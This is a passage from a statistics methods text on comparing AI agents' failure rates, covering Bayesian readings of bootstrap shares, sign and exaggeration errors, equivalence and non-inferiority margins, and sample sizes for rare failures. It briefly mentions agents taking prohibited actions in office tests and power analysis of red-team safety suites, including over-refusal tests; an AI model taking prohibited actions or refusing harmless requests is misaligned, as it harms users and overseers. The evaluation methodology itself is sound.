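*Bootstrap confidence levels for phylogenetic trees* (Efron, Halloran and Holmes, 1996) explains why the two nearly agree. Biologists measure their confidence in a branch of an evolutionary tree by the share of bootstrap replicates that contain it. In a simple model with normally distributed noise and a flat prior, the bootstrap distribution and the posterior distribution are identical. If a straight line separates the region where the claim is true from the region where it is false, the share of replicates also equals one minus the one-sided P value. In the paper's example, the bootstrap share, the posterior probability and one minus the P value are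 all 93.3%.

A comparison of two agents has such a straight boundary, the line where their failure rates are equal. When the boundary is curved, the share of replicates and the confidence level from a test diverge. In a second example from the same paper, they were 94.9% and 91.4%. A claim such as "A is the worst of these five agents" has a boundary with corners, so the share of replicates is a less reliable guide for that kind of claim.

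For two agents and a uniform prior, the posterior probability that s is below one half equals the probability of at least b + 1 heads in b + c + 1 fair coin tosses. When A has more failures, this is exactly half the two-sided mid-p value. In the example, mid-p is 0.24 and half of it is 0.12, so the posterior probability that s is above one half is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. Reporting the 88% next to the P value therefore restates the same evidence in a form that sounds more favourable to the claim.

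The restated number is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because equally good agents often produce one like it. When A and B have the same failure rate and disagree on 17 tasks, the disagreements split 11 to 6 or more unevenly in a third of test sets. Each of those splits would be restated as a probability of at least 88% that one of the agents is worse than the other.

The uniform prior also reads a great deal into very little data. Suppose that only one task is discordant and A is the agent that fails it. The exact P value is 1, the weakest possible evidence against equality, yet the posterior probability that A fails more often is 75%. The prior produces this figure because it considers a population in which 95% of discordant tasks go against A as plausible as one in which they split evenly. For two versions of the same agent, nearly even splits are often more believable. Other priors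 give different answers for the split of 11 to 6:

| Prior belief | Probability that A fails more often |
|---|---|
| Every split is equally plausible | 88% |
| The split is probably between 29% and 71% | 80% |
| Even odds that the agents are exactly equal; otherwise every split is equally plausible | 33% |

The second row uses a beta prior with both parameters equal to 10, which puts 95% of its probability in that range. The third prior would be odd for two different models, which are unlikely to have exactly the same failure rate. It makes more sense if B is A with one sentence of its instructions reworded, since that change may have no effect. Under this prior, the probability that the agents have the same failure rate is 63% given the data.

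The figures of 86% and 88% also depend on every assumption behind the interval. In the clustered version of the example, where the standard error is 1.45 points, the same kind of calculation gives only about 75%. These percentages don't measure the size of the difference either, because they count a difference of 0.01 points against A the same as one of 2 points.

Koehn described a system that wins in 95% of replicates as better "with 95% statistical significance", which can lead readers to treat that share as the probability that the conclusion is right. Efron and Tibshirani were more guarded in 1998, calling the resampling answer to the general problem "possibly naive". The share of replicates is a reasonable rough summary of a lopsided result, but an evaluator who wants a probability should state a prior and show how much the answer depends on it.

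### Sign errors and exaggeration

Even a significant result would reveal little about two nearly equal agents. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) propose assuming a true difference, imagining a repeat of the experiment, and calculating three quantities. The power is the probability that the repeat is significant. The Type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true difference.

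Suppose that A truly fails 0.3 points more often than B and that the standard error is 0.82 points, as in the running example. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.6 points from zero. Under the normal approximation, 5.5% of experiments give an estimate above +1.6 and 1.0% give one below −1.6. So about 6.5% of experiments are significant, and about 15% of those (1.0 out of 6.5) wrongly indicate that B fails more often. In magnitude, every significant estimate is more than five times the true difference (1.6/0.3), and the average is 6.5 times.

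The table repeats the calculation for other true differences, with the same standard error:

| True difference (points) | Significant results | Wrong sign, if significant | Average exaggeration | Wrong sign, if not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 36% | 19 times | 46% |
| 0.3 | 6.5% | 15% | 6.5 times | 37% |
| 1.0 | 23% | 0.3% | 2.1 times | 14% |
| 2.3 | 80% | under 0.01% | 1.1 times | 1% |

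Null contrasts get the direction wrong more often than significant results do. If the true difference is 0.3 points, 37% of null contrasts have the wrong sign. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) found that sign errors become negligible once power exceeds about 30%. Exaggeration remains a problem at higher power, since even the smallest significant estimate is larger than the true difference whenever power is below 50%.

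Gelman and Carlin developed these ideas in response to a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48%. The 8-point difference was significant (standard error 3.3 points, P = 0.015), but earlier research on births had mostly found differences of around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result in such a survey would have about a 40% chance of having the wrong sign and would overstate the size of the difference by a factor of 25 on average.

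Low power is common in other fields too. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates a median power of 13% for the clinical trials it studied, which implies that a significant result exaggerates the effect by a factor of about 2.9. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated comparisons of two language-technology classifiers on the same test set. Both kinds of error grew when the test set was smaller, the true difference was smaller or the systems agreed on fewer items.

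Choosing the true difference to assume is the hard part. Gelman and Carlin say it must come from outside the experiment, because an estimate from a small experiment may be exaggerated. An evaluator could use the differences between earlier versions of the agent on much larger test sets, and should try several values. The R package described in *Intro To retrodesign* does the calculation with one command, which for this example is `retro_design_closed_form(0.3, 0.82)`.

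Some methodologists consider these error rates unnecessary. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls Type S errors conceptually incoherent and argues that existing error rates already cover them. Replication Index also considers ordinary power analysis enough, since high power protects against both missed effects and sign errors. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero and reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would be significant. Gelman, in a reply that Lakens published with his criticism, defends the calculations as a way to understand what happens when researchers select results for significance.

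Neither side disputes that significant results from small experiments tend to be exaggerated. They disagree mainly about which tool to use. For a comparison of agents, the critical effect size of 1.6 points is easier to report because it requires no guess about the true difference. Gelman and Carlin's calculation is also useful when outside evidence suggests that the true difference is far below 1.6 points, because it then shows that this test was very unlikely to give a trustworthy significant result.

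### Acting on the point estimate

Even though the interval contains zero, the observed difference of 1.0 point is still the value most compatible with the data. If the agents cost the same, their failures are equally harmful and nothing else distinguishes them, B is the better choice. Someone who has to use one of the two agents has no reason to require significance first. Greenland and colleagues likewise argue that a statistical test should never be the only input to a decision.

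The expected losses also favor B. With a flat prior, choosing B leads on average to about 0.04 points of avoidable failures, from the cases in which A is better, while choosing A leads to about 1.04. Mistakes about direction are most likely when the true difference is small, so they add few failures. If the true difference is 0.3 points, the agent with fewer observed failures will often be the worse one, but choosing it adds only 0.3 points to the failure rate.

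A more sceptical prior weakens the case for B but doesn't change the choice, as long as the prior favours neither agent. Suppose past comparisons suggest that true differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Combining this prior with the data shrinks the best estimate from 1.0 to 0.27 points and lowers the probability that A fails more often from 89% to 74%.

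The size of the estimate does matter when the options have different costs. Suppose B is more expensive and worth the extra money only if it prevents at least 50 failures per 10,000 tasks, or 0.5 points. The raw estimate of 1.0 point favours paying for B, but the shrunken estimate of 0.27 does not. Whether shrinking improves the decision depends on the prior. According to *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), a paper on experiments that compare two versions of a product, a well-fitted prior partly corrects exaggerated estimates, but a poorly fitted one can leave the exaggeration in place or make it worse.

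Acting on the point estimate is therefore most reasonable when the choice cannot wait, is easy to reverse, and costs about the same either way. It is less reasonable if A is already in use and replacing it carries risks, or if B was the best of many candidates, because luck then probably explains more of its lead. If a wrong choice could cause serious harm, the evaluator may be able to run more tasks or deploy neither agent.

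A published claim that "A fails more often than B" needs stronger evidence than a null contrast like this one. Someone who picks the wrong agent loses only the true difference, which may be tiny, but a wrong claim about direction is just as false however small the difference is. If true differences were typically 0.3 points and evaluators announced a direction after every null contrast from a test like this one, 37% of the announcements would be wrong. Other people would then rely on those announcements for decisions with different stakes, often without seeing how weak the evidence was.

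The estimate still belongs in the publication. Replication Index argues that reporting results regardless of significance is the most effective remedy for selection bias. Small studies reported this way can also be combined later, as with the four splits of 11 to 6. An evaluator who chose B could write: "A failed 15 of 500 tasks and B failed 10, a difference of 1.0 point (95% interval −0.6 to 2.6). We chose B because the agents cost the same, but this test does not establish which one fails more often."

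## Showing that two failure rates are close enough

An evaluator often wants to claim that two agents fail about equally often, for example to justify switching to the cheaper one. A null contrast doesn't support that claim, because a small or noisy test will often produce one even when the agents differ. An equivalence test instead starts from the hypothesis that the difference is big enough to matter, and the evaluator can claim the rates are close enough only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

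The evaluator has to set an equivalence margin, the largest difference in failure rates that would not affect the decision, before seeing the data.

### Two one-sided tests

The standard procedure comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug must show that its product delivers about as much of the drug to the bloodstream as the original. Analysts used to call the two equivalent if a test found no significant difference and had an estimated 80% power to detect a difference as large as the margin. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987) showed that this method can pass an imprecise study and fail a more precise one. Suppose the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the drugs pass as equivalent. Reducing the standard error to 2 makes the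 difference significant, so they fail, even though the more precise study is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommended two separate tests instead, each one-sided and at the 5% level. For two agents and a margin of m points, the hypotheses to reject are:

1. A's failure rate is higher than B's by m or more.
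2. B's failure rate is higher than A's by m or more.

If the test rejects both hypotheses (that the difference is at least m, and that it is at most −m), the agents are equivalent within m. In the running example, the difference is 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.82. With a margin of 2 points, the test rejects the second hypothesis, because the estimate is 3.6 standard errors from −2 (P = 0.0001). It does not reject the first, because the estimate is only 1.2 standard errors from +2 (P = 0.11), so the test does not establish equivalence.

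A 90% interval gives the same answer as the two tests, because both reject exactly when the interval lies entirely inside the margin. Here it runs from −0.35 to +2.35, and the upper end is above the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5% in one tail. The true difference can't be both above +m and below −m, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

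Failing the test does not show that the agents differ by more than 2 points. With a standard error of 0.82, the agents would have failed the test with any margin below 1.35 points, even if the observed difference had been zero. Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997) constructed more powerful tests in *An unbiased test for the bioequivalence problem*, but readers can check the two one-sided tests against a published 90% interval.

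A difference can also be statistically significant and within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 percentage points and found that all 12 models it tested for equivalence were equally good in both languages by that standard. For four of them, a paired test also found a significant gap between the languages, of up to 4.8 points. These results are compatible because a gap can be real but small, though whether 4.8 points counts as small depends entirely on the choice of margin.

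### Non-inferiority

Often only one direction matters. A team that wants to replace agent A with a cheaper agent B needs to know that B is not much worse, but doesn't need to rule out that B is better. A non-inferiority test therefore uses only one of the two one-sided tests.

Suppose the team set a margin of 1 point. The hypothesis to reject is that B fails at least 1 point more often than A, a difference of −1.0 or lower. The observed difference of +1.0 is 2.4 standard errors above −1.0, so P = 0.008 (0.012 with the test behind Tango's interval). The team can conclude from this null contrast that B fails at most 1 point more often than A, which is enough to justify the switch if a 1-point increase would be acceptable.

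The same data do not justify replacing B with A, since A might fail 2.35 points more often. An evaluator can test both directions without correcting for multiple tests, because at most one of the two claims can be false.

Drug regulators are usually stricter about the significance level. In its existing guideline, the European regulator, EMA, uses a two-sided 95% interval to judge non-inferiority, which is equivalent to a one-sided test at 2.5%. B passes that too, since the lower end of the 95% interval is −0.6, or −0.7 by Tango's method. But the conclusion depends on the tasks being independent. In the clustered version of the example, where the standard error is 1.45 points, the 90% interval starts at −1.4, so the team could not rule out a 1-point increase.

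### Bounded and inconclusive nulls

Once there is a margin, a null contrast can be classified as bounded or inconclusive. It is bounded if the interval excludes every difference that matters, and inconclusive if the interval contains zero and also some differences that matter. The classification depends on the claim as well as the data:

| Claim about the running example | 90% interval must stay | Result |
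|---|---|---|
| A and B are within 2 points | between −2 and +2 | Inconclusive |
| A and B are within 3 points | between −3 and +3 | Bounded |
| B fails at most 1 point more than A | above −1 | Bounded |
| A fails at most 1 point more than B | below +1 | Inconclusive |

The Python package *paired-eval* makes this distinction in its output by giving each non-significant comparison one of three labels. It labels a comparison "uninformative" if it lacks data and "powerless" if it lacks discordant pairs. For the third label, "bounded null", it also reports the effect that the comparison rules out.

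Inconclusive results are common. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected public test results for 1,707 pairings of a task with a model and its compressed version. Among the older, community-made versions, 5% were equivalent to the original within 2 points, 27% were significantly different, and 69% were inconclusive. For one vendor's more recent models, 78% were inconclusive.

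Small agent studies have the same problem. *Stateful CARS* (2026) set a margin of 0.10 in advance for a comparison on 15 tasks. Four of its six variants failed the non-inferiority test only because their intervals were wider than the margin. Two variants of the same configuration gave differences of −0.133 and +0.133. The paper rightly treats the failed tests as a lack of data, not as evidence of harm.

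Two other papers from 2026 are careful about the distinction, though both rely partly on power calculations to make it. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 language models on four grading tasks to see whether models that grade other models' work change their verdicts when the grading instructions are reworded. For each model and task, they measured how much less often the verdicts agreed between two wordings than between repeats of the same wording. They treated a loss of agreement below 0.02 as too small to matter, and disclose that they set this threshold after seeing the first model's results.

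The paper describes 36 of its 87 usable comparisons as "uninformative rather than null". In each of these, the estimated loss is smaller than the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true loss that would produce a significant result 80% of the time. This caution is justified because an earlier version, with three models from one company, reported no meaningful loss when models judged whether statements were factually correct. With 24 models, the average loss on that task was 0.057, nearly three times the threshold.

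They also decline to report a null for the task with the smallest loss, in which models judge which of two passages is more relevant to a query. The average loss was 0.034, with a 90% interval from about 0.015 to 0.053 after allowing for similarities between models from the same company. So rewording probably has some effect on this task, but the effect could be above or below 0.02.

However, comparing an estimate with its minimum detectable effect is a poor way to identify inconclusive results. An estimate very close to zero always falls below the minimum detectable effect, however large the sample, so the rule would call even a very precise null uninformative. One of the 36 shows the problem. For Qwen 3.6 Flash on the relevance task, the 95% interval for the change in agreement runs from −0.014 to +0.018, entirely within 0.02 of zero. By the interval rule that null is bounded. (Since the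 threshold came after some of the results, the label is descriptive here and not a formal test.)

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) tested whether two older models follow expected utility, the rule of choosing the option with the best probability-weighted outcome, less closely at higher temperatures. In decisions about insurance claims, GPT-4o's score for following this rule fell by about 25 units per unit of temperature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 2.9, with a 90% credible interval from a fall of 43 to a rise of 31.

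Helzner found an effect of temperature in GPT-4o but calls the Claude result inconclusive, having calculated that the experiment could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or more. That is 12 times the estimate for Claude and larger than the effect found in GPT-4o. Claude's interval alone would have supported the same conclusion, because it includes a fall of 25. Helzner puts the probability that GPT-4o's slope is steeper than Claude's at 82%, which suggests a difference between the models but does not establish one.

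### Choosing a margin when failures are rare

A margin of 2 points sounds strict, and for an agent that fails 20% of its tasks it is. For one that fails 2%, it allows the failure rate to double. The table compares it with a ratio margin of 1.25, which allows a new agent at most 25% more failures than the old one:

| Old agent's failure rate | Highest rate allowed by a 2-point margin | Increase | Highest rate allowed by a ratio of 1.25 |
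|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 1.1 times | 25% |
| 5% | 7% | 1.4 times | 6.3% |
| 2% | 4% | 2 times | 2.5% |
| 0.9% | 2.9% | 3.2 times | 1.1% |

The last row uses the rate at which the best models took prohibited actions in Zhao and Lin's office tests. It would be hard to defend calling an agent "equivalent" if it took such actions three times as often.

Ratio margins have a long history. Bioequivalence limits are conventionally 0.80 to 1.25, and Schuirmann notes that experts may define the limits either as fixed numbers or as proportions of the reference product's average. For failure rates, an approximate 90% interval for the ratio is

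exp(ln(15/10) ± 1.645 × √(17/(15 × 10)))

where 15 and 10 are the two agents' failures and 17 is the number of discordant tasks. This gives 0.86 to 2.6, so A may fail 2.6 times as often as B. Taking reciprocals, B fails at most 1.16 times as often as A, which is within a ratio margin of 1.25. At the stricter 2.5% level the limit is 1.29, and B just misses.

Ratios are hard to estimate precisely when failures are rare. Even if the observed ratio were exactly 1, the example would need about six times as many failures to place the whole interval between 0.80 and 1.25. If the old agent has no failures, the ratio is undefined. Setting the margin at 25% of B's *observed* rate doesn't avoid the need for more data, because that margin varies with the sample. The test must still account for the uncertainty in B's rate, as the ratio interval does.

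It is better to start from the harm a failure causes than from either convention when choosing the margin. If an agent handles 10,000 requests a month, a 1-point margin allows 100 extra failures a month. That may be acceptable in exchange for lower costs if a failure means a customer has to ask again, but not if it means an unauthorized payment. Schuirmann assigns the choice to experts in the subject and explicitly not to the statistician. The EMA requires a justification on both clinical and statistical grounds, and says that no single rule can cover every case.

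For agents with low failure rates, it makes sense to derive an absolute margin from the acceptable number of extra failures, then convert it to a ratio as a check. If the old agent fails 2% of tasks, a margin of 1 percentage point permits a 50% increase in failures, and the people who approve the release should know that.

### Margins that make the claim too easy

The simplest abuse is to claim equivalence without a margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". The other six each gave a number, but it was the measured result, not a standard the result had to meet.

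A stated margin can still be too wide. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) describes two trials of ximelagatran, a possible replacement for the blood thinner warfarin. Both met a pre-specified non-inferiority margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and other clots. The FDA refused approval, partly because its advisers judged that margin too generous and partly because of possible liver damage.

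A margin can also depend on how noisy the test is. With five baseline runs, *Operon-S1* (2026), a study of biomedical agents, sets its margin at 1.25 times the standard deviation of the baseline's score between runs. The rule is explicit, but the margin widens as the baseline becomes more erratic, and users don't become more willing to accept failures because the old agent was unpredictable. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) has a better justification for its margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale. This margin is smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters, and the paper also reports results at 5 and 7 points.

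A small change to the margin can change the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared designs for a type of language model and found 5 of 10 pairs equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all 10 with a margin of 0.03. An author who saw both results before choosing a margin could report either one.

The test set itself can be padded. Adding 500 easy tasks that both agents pass would change the 90% interval in the running example to −0.2 to +1.2 points. The agents would now pass the 2-point equivalence test that they failed before. The ratio interval would stay at 0.86 to 2.6, which is another reason to report it. (If half of real requests are that easy, adding such tasks is legitimate, but the evaluator should decide on the mix before testing.)

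Failure rates can also rise over a series of releases even when each test is fair. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that its bounds do not limit how much small changes accumulate over repeated rounds. If each of five releases is 1 percentage point worse than the last and passes a 1-point non-inferiority test against it, a failure rate of 2% becomes 7%. Comparing every release with a fixed reference version prevents this.

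Statisticians disagree about what to do when nobody set a margin in advance. Campbell and Gustafson argue that the margin must be independent of the data but need not be written down beforehand. In one case the FDA accepted a non-inferiority claim for an inhaled insulin whose maker had specified no margin, because a standard margin for insulins already existed. An analyst who instead picks the smallest margin that the data satisfy will always conclude equivalence, so the test provides no protection against error. In the running example, that margin is about 2.4 points.

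Koobs and Koning (2026) reply in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that this smallest margin is still worth reporting as a bound, not as a passed test. The statement "With 95% confidence, A fails at most 2.35 points more often than B" carries a valid guarantee, and readers can compare the bound with the difference that matters for their own decisions. They consider a fixed margin appropriate only when the loss depends solely on which side of it the true difference lies. The analyst must still fix the confidence level in advance, unless using Koobs and Koning's more conservative method for choosing it afterwards.

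For published comparisons, Koobs and Koning have the better argument, since readers will have different margins. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* follows a similar practice. It calls the margins it reads off its data "exclusion bounds" and treats one of them as inconclusive because it is too wide to be useful. A developer deciding whether to release an agent, however, should commit to a margin beforehand, because they will be most tempted to find the result acceptable once they know it.

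### Equivalence with few discordant tasks

When few tasks are discordant, the simple formula and the percentile bootstrap give intervals that are too narrow. In an ordinary comparison, this can lead readers to see a difference that isn't there. In an equivalence test, it can lead them to accept two failure rates as close enough when they are not, which is the worse error if the failures are dangerous.

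If no tasks are discordant, either method gives a zero-width interval, which lies inside any margin. With 100 tasks, this would appear to prove the agents equivalent to within a thousandth of a point. Tango's 90% interval for the same result is −2.6 to +2.6 points, which supports equivalence within 3 points but not within 2.

These false claims can be frequent. Suppose the margin is 1 point, A fails alone on 1% of tasks in the population, and B never fails alone. The true difference then equals the margin, so a valid test would lead to a claim of equivalence at most 5% of the time. With 100 tasks, the bootstrap and the simple formula both lead to that claim 37% of the time, whenever the sample contains no discordant task. Tango's interval never does, because 100 tasks are too few to support so narrow a margin. With 500 tasks, the rate of false claims is still 12% for the simple formula, compared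 with 4% for Tango's interval.

Repeated runs can cause the same fault, because run averages on a fixed set of tasks leave out task noise. For the steady agents described earlier, an interval based on these averages would have zero width. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested equivalence within 5 points using only three run-level averages for each condition, and its records did not allow pairing results by task.

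Even a sound equivalence result concerns only the failure rates, and two agents with the same rate may fail different tasks. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same score as the original, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. An evaluator who plans to replace one agent with another should therefore also read the discordant tasks, since six new failures on payments may matter more than eleven old ones on calendar entries.

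## How many tasks and runs a claim needs

If A's true failure rate is 1 percentage point higher than B's, a test needs about 2,700 tasks to have a good chance of detecting the difference, more than five times as many as in the running example. An evaluator can calculate this number before running anything, using the smallest difference worth finding and a guess at how often one agent will fail a task that the other passes.

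### From discordance to sample size

The usual target is an 80% chance of a significant result, called 80% power. A significant estimate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and 80% of estimates lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true difference. The true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

With one run per task, the standard error is √((D − δ²)/n), where D is the discordance, δ the true difference and n the number of tasks. Setting δ to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

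n = 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ²

Detecting a difference of 1 point with a discordance of 3.4% requires 7.85 × (0.034 − 0.0001)/0.0001, or about 2,700 tasks. The mid-p McNemar test requires about the same number, and the more conservative exact test about 200 more. Raising the power to 90% requires about 3,600 tasks in total. Detecting a difference of 0.5 points at the original power requires about 10,700, because the number of tasks grows with the inverse square of the difference.

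If the number of tasks is fixed, the same relation gives the minimum detectable effect:

δ = 2.80 × √(D/n)

With 500 tasks, the smallest difference the comparison can reliably detect is 2.3 points, which is more than B's failure rate of 2.0%. If the true difference were that size, on average A alone would fail about 14 tasks and B alone about 3. A true difference of 1.6 points would still give a significant result about half the time, so 2.3 points is not a sharp cutoff.

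Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. That advice doesn't work for rare failures. At 3.4% discordance, the minimum detectable effect with 1,000 tasks is 1.6 points, which is more than half of A's failure rate.

Equivalence claims need similar numbers of tasks. Showing that two agents are within 1 point of each other requires both one-sided tests to succeed, so the multiplier is (1.645 + 1.28)² = 8.56 instead of 7.85. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires 8.56 × 0.034/0.0001, or about 2,900 tasks. If the true difference is 0.5 points, only half the margin is left, and the requirement rises to about 8,400 tasks. A non-inferiority claim with the same margin and no true difference needs about 2,100, since only one test has to succeed.

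Testing several differences at once takes even more tasks. With ten comparisons and a significance level of 0.5% for each, finding a 1-point difference takes about 4,500 tasks. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether details such as an applicant's gender change a model's hiring or loan decisions. It tested 30 to 190 details per model, which lowered the significance level for each to between 0.03% and 0.16%. With 800 pairs of applications and an assumed discordance of 20%, the minimum detectable effect is 4.4 points at the 5% level and 6.5 points at the 0.1% level.

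### Guessing the discordance

Two comparisons with the same number of tasks can have very different minimum detectable effects. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, treats a 3.0-point gain from injecting extra evidence as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from selecting different frames. Both comparisons used the same number of questions, but injecting evidence changed fewer outcomes, which lowers the minimum detectable effect.

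The discordance can't be smaller than the difference between the failure rates or larger than their sum. If A fails 3% of tasks and B fails 2%, it is between 1% and 5%:

| Share of B's failures that A also has | Discordance | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0% | 780 |
| 40%, as in the running example | 3.4% | 2,660 |
| None | 5.0% | 3,920 |

The last column varies because power depends on how lopsided the disagreements are. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, expresses this as the probability that a discordant pair favours one side. For a 1-point difference, that probability is 100% in the top row of the table, 65% in the middle row and 60% in the bottom row.

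Results from earlier versions of the agents are a good basis for guessing the rate of discordant tasks. An evaluator can also correct the guess partway through by counting the discordant tasks without checking which agent failed them. If 18 of the first 300 tasks are discordant, a rate of 6%, the planned number of tasks has to rise from 2,700 to 4,700. Since the count doesn't show which agent is ahead, the evaluator can't use it to stop when one agent leads by chance.

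Watching the difference itself is riskier. Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, tested whether rewriting the notes that AI systems store about users makes different models interpret them more consistently. They checked running averages at five points during data collection, and the full data did not confirm the effect that had seemed most consistent early on. Early looks are acceptable if the plan allows for them. Arcuschin and colleagues started with a small sample and doubled it at each stage, with very strict significance thresholds at first and looser ones later. They also dropped comparisons that were unlikely to become significant. Together these rules cut the number of model calls by about a third.

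Adapting a power calculator for separate samples to a paired comparison can understate the number of tasks needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes a shortcut that multiplies the calculator's sample size per group by one minus the correlation between the systems' scores. With three of the five formulas and tools that Kotawala checked, this gives half the correct number, because their output allows for the variance of only one group. In the running example, the shortcut gives 1,300 tasks instead of 2,700, and a test with 1,300 tasks has only 50% power.

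Used correctly, the paired formula requires fewer tasks than the formula for separate samples. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions. In the running example, the ratio is smaller, at 1.4.

### The six-task floor

The formulas above assume a reasonable number of discordant tasks. When k tasks are discordant and all go the same way, the exact McNemar test gives P = 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six discordant tasks. The minimum is eight at the 1% level, and ten at the 5% level with a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons, which divides the significance level by 20.

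Any disagreement in the other direction raises the bar:

| Tasks that only B fails | Fewest that only A must fail for P < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 17 |

In the running example, B alone fails 6 tasks, so A alone would have had to fail 17 instead of 11. Counting the 4 tasks that both fail, A would have failed 21 tasks, more than twice B's 10.

The floor makes it hard to show that a change has made a reliable agent even more reliable. Suppose an agent fails 3 of 100 tasks, and a new safeguard fixes all three without breaking anything. The split is 3 to 0 and the P value is 0.25. Even fixing every failure cannot produce a significant result here, because the old agent failed too few tasks.

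Sethi (2026) states this as a general limit in *Consistency Is Not Correction* and reports running into it. Sethi tested methods that double-check a language model's answer and sometimes replace it. A method that leaves correct answers alone can change the outcome only on questions the model first got wrong. One set had four such questions and the test needed six, so even a perfect method would have produced a null contrast. Sethi recommends counting the baseline's errors before running the comparison.

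Sethi also recommends recording how often the mechanism took effect. On 60 mathematics problems, none of the double-checking methods replaced any answers, so the comparison could not show whether replacing answers helps.

A test set needs about eight expected baseline failures to have an 80% chance of showing a significant improvement when a change eliminates every failure. That means about 260 tasks at a 3% failure rate, 790 at 1% and 7,900 at 0.1%. This limit applies only to improvements. An agent that passes 97 of 100 tasks has 97 that it could start to fail, so the same small set can reveal a large decline, and six new failures with no fixes would be a significant result.

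*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) compared methods for writing software tests by counting how many planted bugs the tests caught. For three of the four programs, the tests already caught 98.6% to 100% of the bugs, which left very few chances for the methods to differ. The paper therefore reports its null result as "no effect detectable at this design's power" rather than "no effect".

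### Detecting a halving

When failures are rare, an evaluator often cares about a proportional change, such as whether a new agent fails half as often as the old one. The table shows how many tasks this takes, with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level. Each column assumes a different overlap between the agents' failures:

| Old agent's failure rate | Old agent shares all of the new agent's failures | Old agent shares half | Failures unrelated |
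|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 310 | 430 |
| 5% | 310 | 620 | 900 |
| 3% | 520 | 1,040 | 1,530 |
| 2% | 780 | 1,560 | 2,320 |
| 1% | 1,560 | 3,130 | 4,670 |
| 0.5% | 3,130 | 6,270 | 9,380 |
| 0.1% | 15,700 | 31,400 | 47,100 |

The discordance is half the old agent's failure rate in the first column of results, equal to it in the second and about 1.5 times it in the third. The second column is a reasonable starting point for two related agents. In each of its rows, the test needs about 31 discordant tasks, with roughly three that only the old agent fails for every one that only the new agent fails. If the failure rate drops tenfold, finding that many discordant tasks takes about ten times as many tasks in total.

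*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied this kind of calculation to eight published safety test suites. Kaur assumed that the old model gives a harmful response to 1% of prompts and the new one to 0.5%, then simulated 8,000 comparisons for each suite. Power ranged from 15% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had 23%. Reaching 80% power required about 3,700 prompts per system with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided one. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough power.

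The simulations treat the two systems' results as separate samples, although in practice both systems would answer the same prompts. That is why the two-sided figure matches the last column of the table. If the other system also failed on half of the prompts that the new one failed, a paired one-sided test would need about 2,500 prompts instead of 3,700, which is still more than any of the eight suites contains.

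Kaur's figures are probably too optimistic for the smallest suites. With 250 prompts, the expected counts are 2.5 and 1.25 failures, and the simulations use a large-sample test under which a result of 3 failures to 0 is significant, although it would not be under an exact test. The harm rates are also assumed, and the suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts, for example, are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often. The audit is therefore best read as showing what tests of these sizes can detect, not how good each suite is.

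### Bounding one system

An evaluator may only want to show that B's failure rate is below some limit, which takes far fewer tasks than showing that B fails less often than A.

If a system has failure rate p, the probability of no failures in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which gets its name from the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. No failures in 500 tasks gives an upper bound of 0.6%. A single failure would raise it to about 0.9%. (These are one-sided bounds. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval after no failures is about 3.7/n.)

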